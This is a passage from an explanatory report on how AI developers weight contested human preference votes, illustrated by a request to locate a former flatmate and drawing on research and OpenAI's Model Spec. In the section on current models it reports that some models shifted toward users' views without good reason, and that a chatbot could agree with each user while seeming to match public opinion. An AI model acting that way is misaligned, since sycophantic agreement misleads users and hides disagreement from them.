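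Weighting people has a different effect. Under majority labels, C would beat A if each vote from the smaller camp counted just over 1.2 times. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* accepts that some groups may deserve more influence than others, but argues that the choice of weights should itself be democratic, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that developers can't override the public on technical grounds.

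Developers can also change the result without intending to weight anything, because language models often produce several versions of the same answer. If the candidates included three paraphrases of C instead of one, and people split evenly between the paraphrases, the average vote share would be 56% for A and 55% for C. A would win although nobody had changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses it represents, so near-copies count for less. This is a good reason to reduce some weights, but it is unrelated to how contested a pair is. The remedy also requires somebody to decide when two responses are similar enough to count as copies.

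### The moral arguments about weight

The best argument for giving contested judgments less weight is that a narrow majority has a weak claim to impose its view on everyone else. Six votes out of ten for helping with the flatmate request are also weak evidence that most people favor helping. If the population were evenly divided, there would be a 38% chance that at least six members of a random panel of ten would vote to help. Someone who thinks a chatbot should not settle moral disputes could reasonably want it to learn little from such a vote.

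The chatbot still has to respond, and if the vote has little influence, its response depends on the reference model and on what it learned from other pairs. A model trained mostly on requests for public information might help, and one trained on many requests about harassment might refuse. Nobody chose either default for the flatmate case, and people who dislike the default can't trace it to a vote. Reducing the vote's weight therefore makes most sense when the developer has a better way to decide, such as a published rule that people can criticise.

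One argument for giving ambiguous judgments more weight is that a vote count doesn't show how much harm a mistake could do. If a request could come from a creditor or a stalker, an unhelpful reply would waste some of the creditor's time, but helping the stalker could get someone killed. This is a reason to weight requests by the harm a mistake could do. Disagreement is a poor measure of that harm, because annotators also disagree about how long a poem should be and may all agree about a request with serious consequences.

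Giving ambiguous judgments more weight can also keep a minority's view from being lost among thousands of easy examples, but only if the training target includes the minority's votes. If the target is only the majority label, the extra weight pushes the model further from the minority's view.

Even with soft labels, giving disagreement extra weight gives people a reason to disagree. Suppose a developer triples the weight of every pair that receives at least one dissenting vote. A campaigner who joins the annotators can triple the influence of any pair they choose by voting against the consensus. Their share of the vote stays the same, but the pair has more effect on how the model treats similar requests. An annotator who sincerely holds an unusual view would have the same power. Developers could require several independent dissenters before adding weight, though this would deny the extra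 weight to small minorities as well as to the campaigner.

Proportional treatment seems wrong for some disagreements, even sincere ones. If 40% of annotators thought the chatbot should help the manager in OpenAI's CoVal survey who wanted to avoid hiring women, helping 40% of such managers would be a mistake, because women's claim to fair treatment doesn't depend on how many people recognise it. For the same reason, a response that demeans an ethnic minority doesn't become acceptable just because most annotators belong to other groups and see no problem with it.

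*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that firm safety, legal and privacy requirements restrict the possible responses before any vote. If information is missing, the model asks for it, declines to answer or refers the case to someone else. The system should present several positions, adapt to the context or turn to a participatory decision only if a lasting disagreement remains within those limits.

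But people also disagree about which claims are basic rights and how far they extend. In the flatmate case, one side could appeal to privacy and the other to the right to recover a debt. Whoever writes a list of protected rights would have to settle such disputes. The list is still an improvement if it is public and open to challenge, unlike example weights hidden in training code.

The annotators may also be the wrong people to ask. Bao and colleagues count people as legitimate stakeholders if a decision materially affects their welfare or rights, among other grounds. In the flatmate case, that includes the person the user wants to find. Ten annotators who picture themselves as creditors could all vote to help, but we would learn little from their agreement about what people hiding from a violent former partner would accept.

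### Agreement about how to handle disagreement

People who disagree about an issue may still agree about how a chatbot should deal with it. Opponents and supporters of universal basic income might both be satisfied with a response that sets out the main arguments and the evidence. If so, annotators could judge how a response handles the dispute, and their votes would be much less divided.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, give a general reason to expect this. They argue that people who disagree deeply can live together without shared goals because they share ways of preventing and resolving conflicts, including norms about what is appropriate in a given setting. Leibo and colleagues warn that trying to align AI with one set of values may lead one group to impose its values on others. But they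 also stress that these norms vary with context. What suits a comedy-writing assistant would not suit a teaching assistant, so agreement about how to handle a topic may not carry over from one product to another.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of whether the public agreed with its Model Spec, a public description of how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The survey matches the one behind CoVal in size and design. Participants ranked responses, a language model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on the sections about honesty, fairness and objectivity, and on expressing uncertainty. It was lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

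This evidence is encouraging but indirect. Participants never voted on the rules, and they may have ranked a response highly because it was clear or informative. The model that applied the Spec had learned from human preferences, so its judgments may have matched people's for reasons that had little to do with the Spec. An average of 80% can also include prompts on which participants were divided. OpenAI acknowledges that on some of these "no single default will satisfy everyone".

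CoVal also contains evidence that people disagree about how a model should respond, such as whether it should take a side on universal basic income or object to the manager's request. These disagreements may be milder than those about the issues themselves, but the survey doesn't measure the two separately. A better test would be to ask the same people for their own opinion on an issue and for their judgment of several ways to handle it, then compare how much they disagree on each.

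Setting out both positions works best when the user wants to understand a dispute, but in the flatmate request the user wants practical help. If the chatbot only explains why some people would help and others would refuse, the creditor still has no address, which is in effect what the minority wanted. If it also includes the lawful routes, it gives the help the majority favoured. Asking what the user needs could help an honest creditor who would be satisfied with a court claim, since response C might then be enough, but a stalker can give the same answers.

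Presenting both sides has critics even on questions of opinion. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the Spec's first version, calls it a common institutional solution but "not good enough for high stakes situations". It recommends separating factual claims from value judgments and saying openly when values conflict. On universal basic income, for example, a chatbot could report what pilot schemes found about employment without treating the findings as one side's opinion, then explain that people disagree about how much work should matter.

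### Do current models handle disagreement openly?

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that a chatbot can represent many views across its users while showing each user only one. Suppose 60% of users tell it that creditors deserve help and 40% say that privacy comes first. If it agrees with everybody, no user will meet an objection, yet a test that pools its answers would rate it an excellent match for public opinion because the answers also split 60 to 40.

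Vishwarupe and colleagues want a chatbot to acknowledge the limits of a view, point out when reasonable people disagree, and change its position only for a reason, such as new evidence, rather than because a user repeats a demand. In a small test, two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, tended to move towards the user's view on contested questions and seldom gave good grounds for doing so. Vishwarupe and colleagues attribute this to preference training, because annotators comparing two responses often prefer the one that agrees with them. The researchers recognise that deciding which changes count as principled also requires a value judgment.

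Bao and colleagues tested a wider range of difficult requests. They wrote 91 prompts involving conflicting aims, disagreement between affected groups or missing information, and collected responses from four models. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses dealt properly with the difficulty, or 27.2% if partial successes count. Some failures looked acceptable. One kind of response was suitably cautious but never asked whether the user had authorisation, and another presented the mainstream view as if all the affected groups shared it.

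These figures describe prompts written to be difficult, so they don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. The researchers also defined good handling themselves, and the test doesn't establish that the public agrees with them. But Bao and colleagues identify a likely obstacle to training. When annotators or automated judges compare single responses, a clarifying question can look evasive beside a fluent answer. And if the only candidates are "help" and "refuse", no weight or soft label can teach a third approach, so developers who want one have to include responses like C among the candidates.

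### What developers' rules say

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one because it guesses that the user would like to hear it. This rule addresses the problem that Vishwarupe and colleagues describe. It is stricter in this respect than training on each user's inferred values, which would treat such guesses as useful information.

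The new Spec also limits how far a model may rely on its own judgment of what people want. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model should raise consequences the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. This does little for people outside the conversation, such as the former flatmate. However, Newsroom America describes the Spec's value of care as including attention to the circumstances of everyone affected.

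Under the Spec's chain of command, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends this arrangement by arguing that training a model to obey only the instructions OpenAI considers good for society would put the company "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The chain of command leaves more to users, but OpenAI still makes moral judgments when it chooses the boundaries and defaults. It also has interests of its own. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals.

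Public input has a limited role. After the 2025 survey, OpenAI adopted some of the changes that participants' rankings suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. It said it would be less likely to accept changes to rules higher in the chain of command. Its reviewers also considered risks that participants would not have seen in a single conversation, such as large-scale political manipulation. Such risks are a fair reason not to follow a vote automatically, but this means the company decides when the public's view prevails. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance in the new version.

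Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. Rules are easier for outsiders to check, while an appeal to character leaves more to the model's judgment in unforeseen cases.

Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The flatmate request is a difficult case. Mowshowitz notes that the rules users can't override now put more emphasis on the exposure of private personal information and on lawbreaking. Response A recommends public registers and the courts, so it breaks no law, but it could still help someone find a person who is hiding from them. A developer could defend any of the three responses under such rules, and annotators asked to apply them might well split again.
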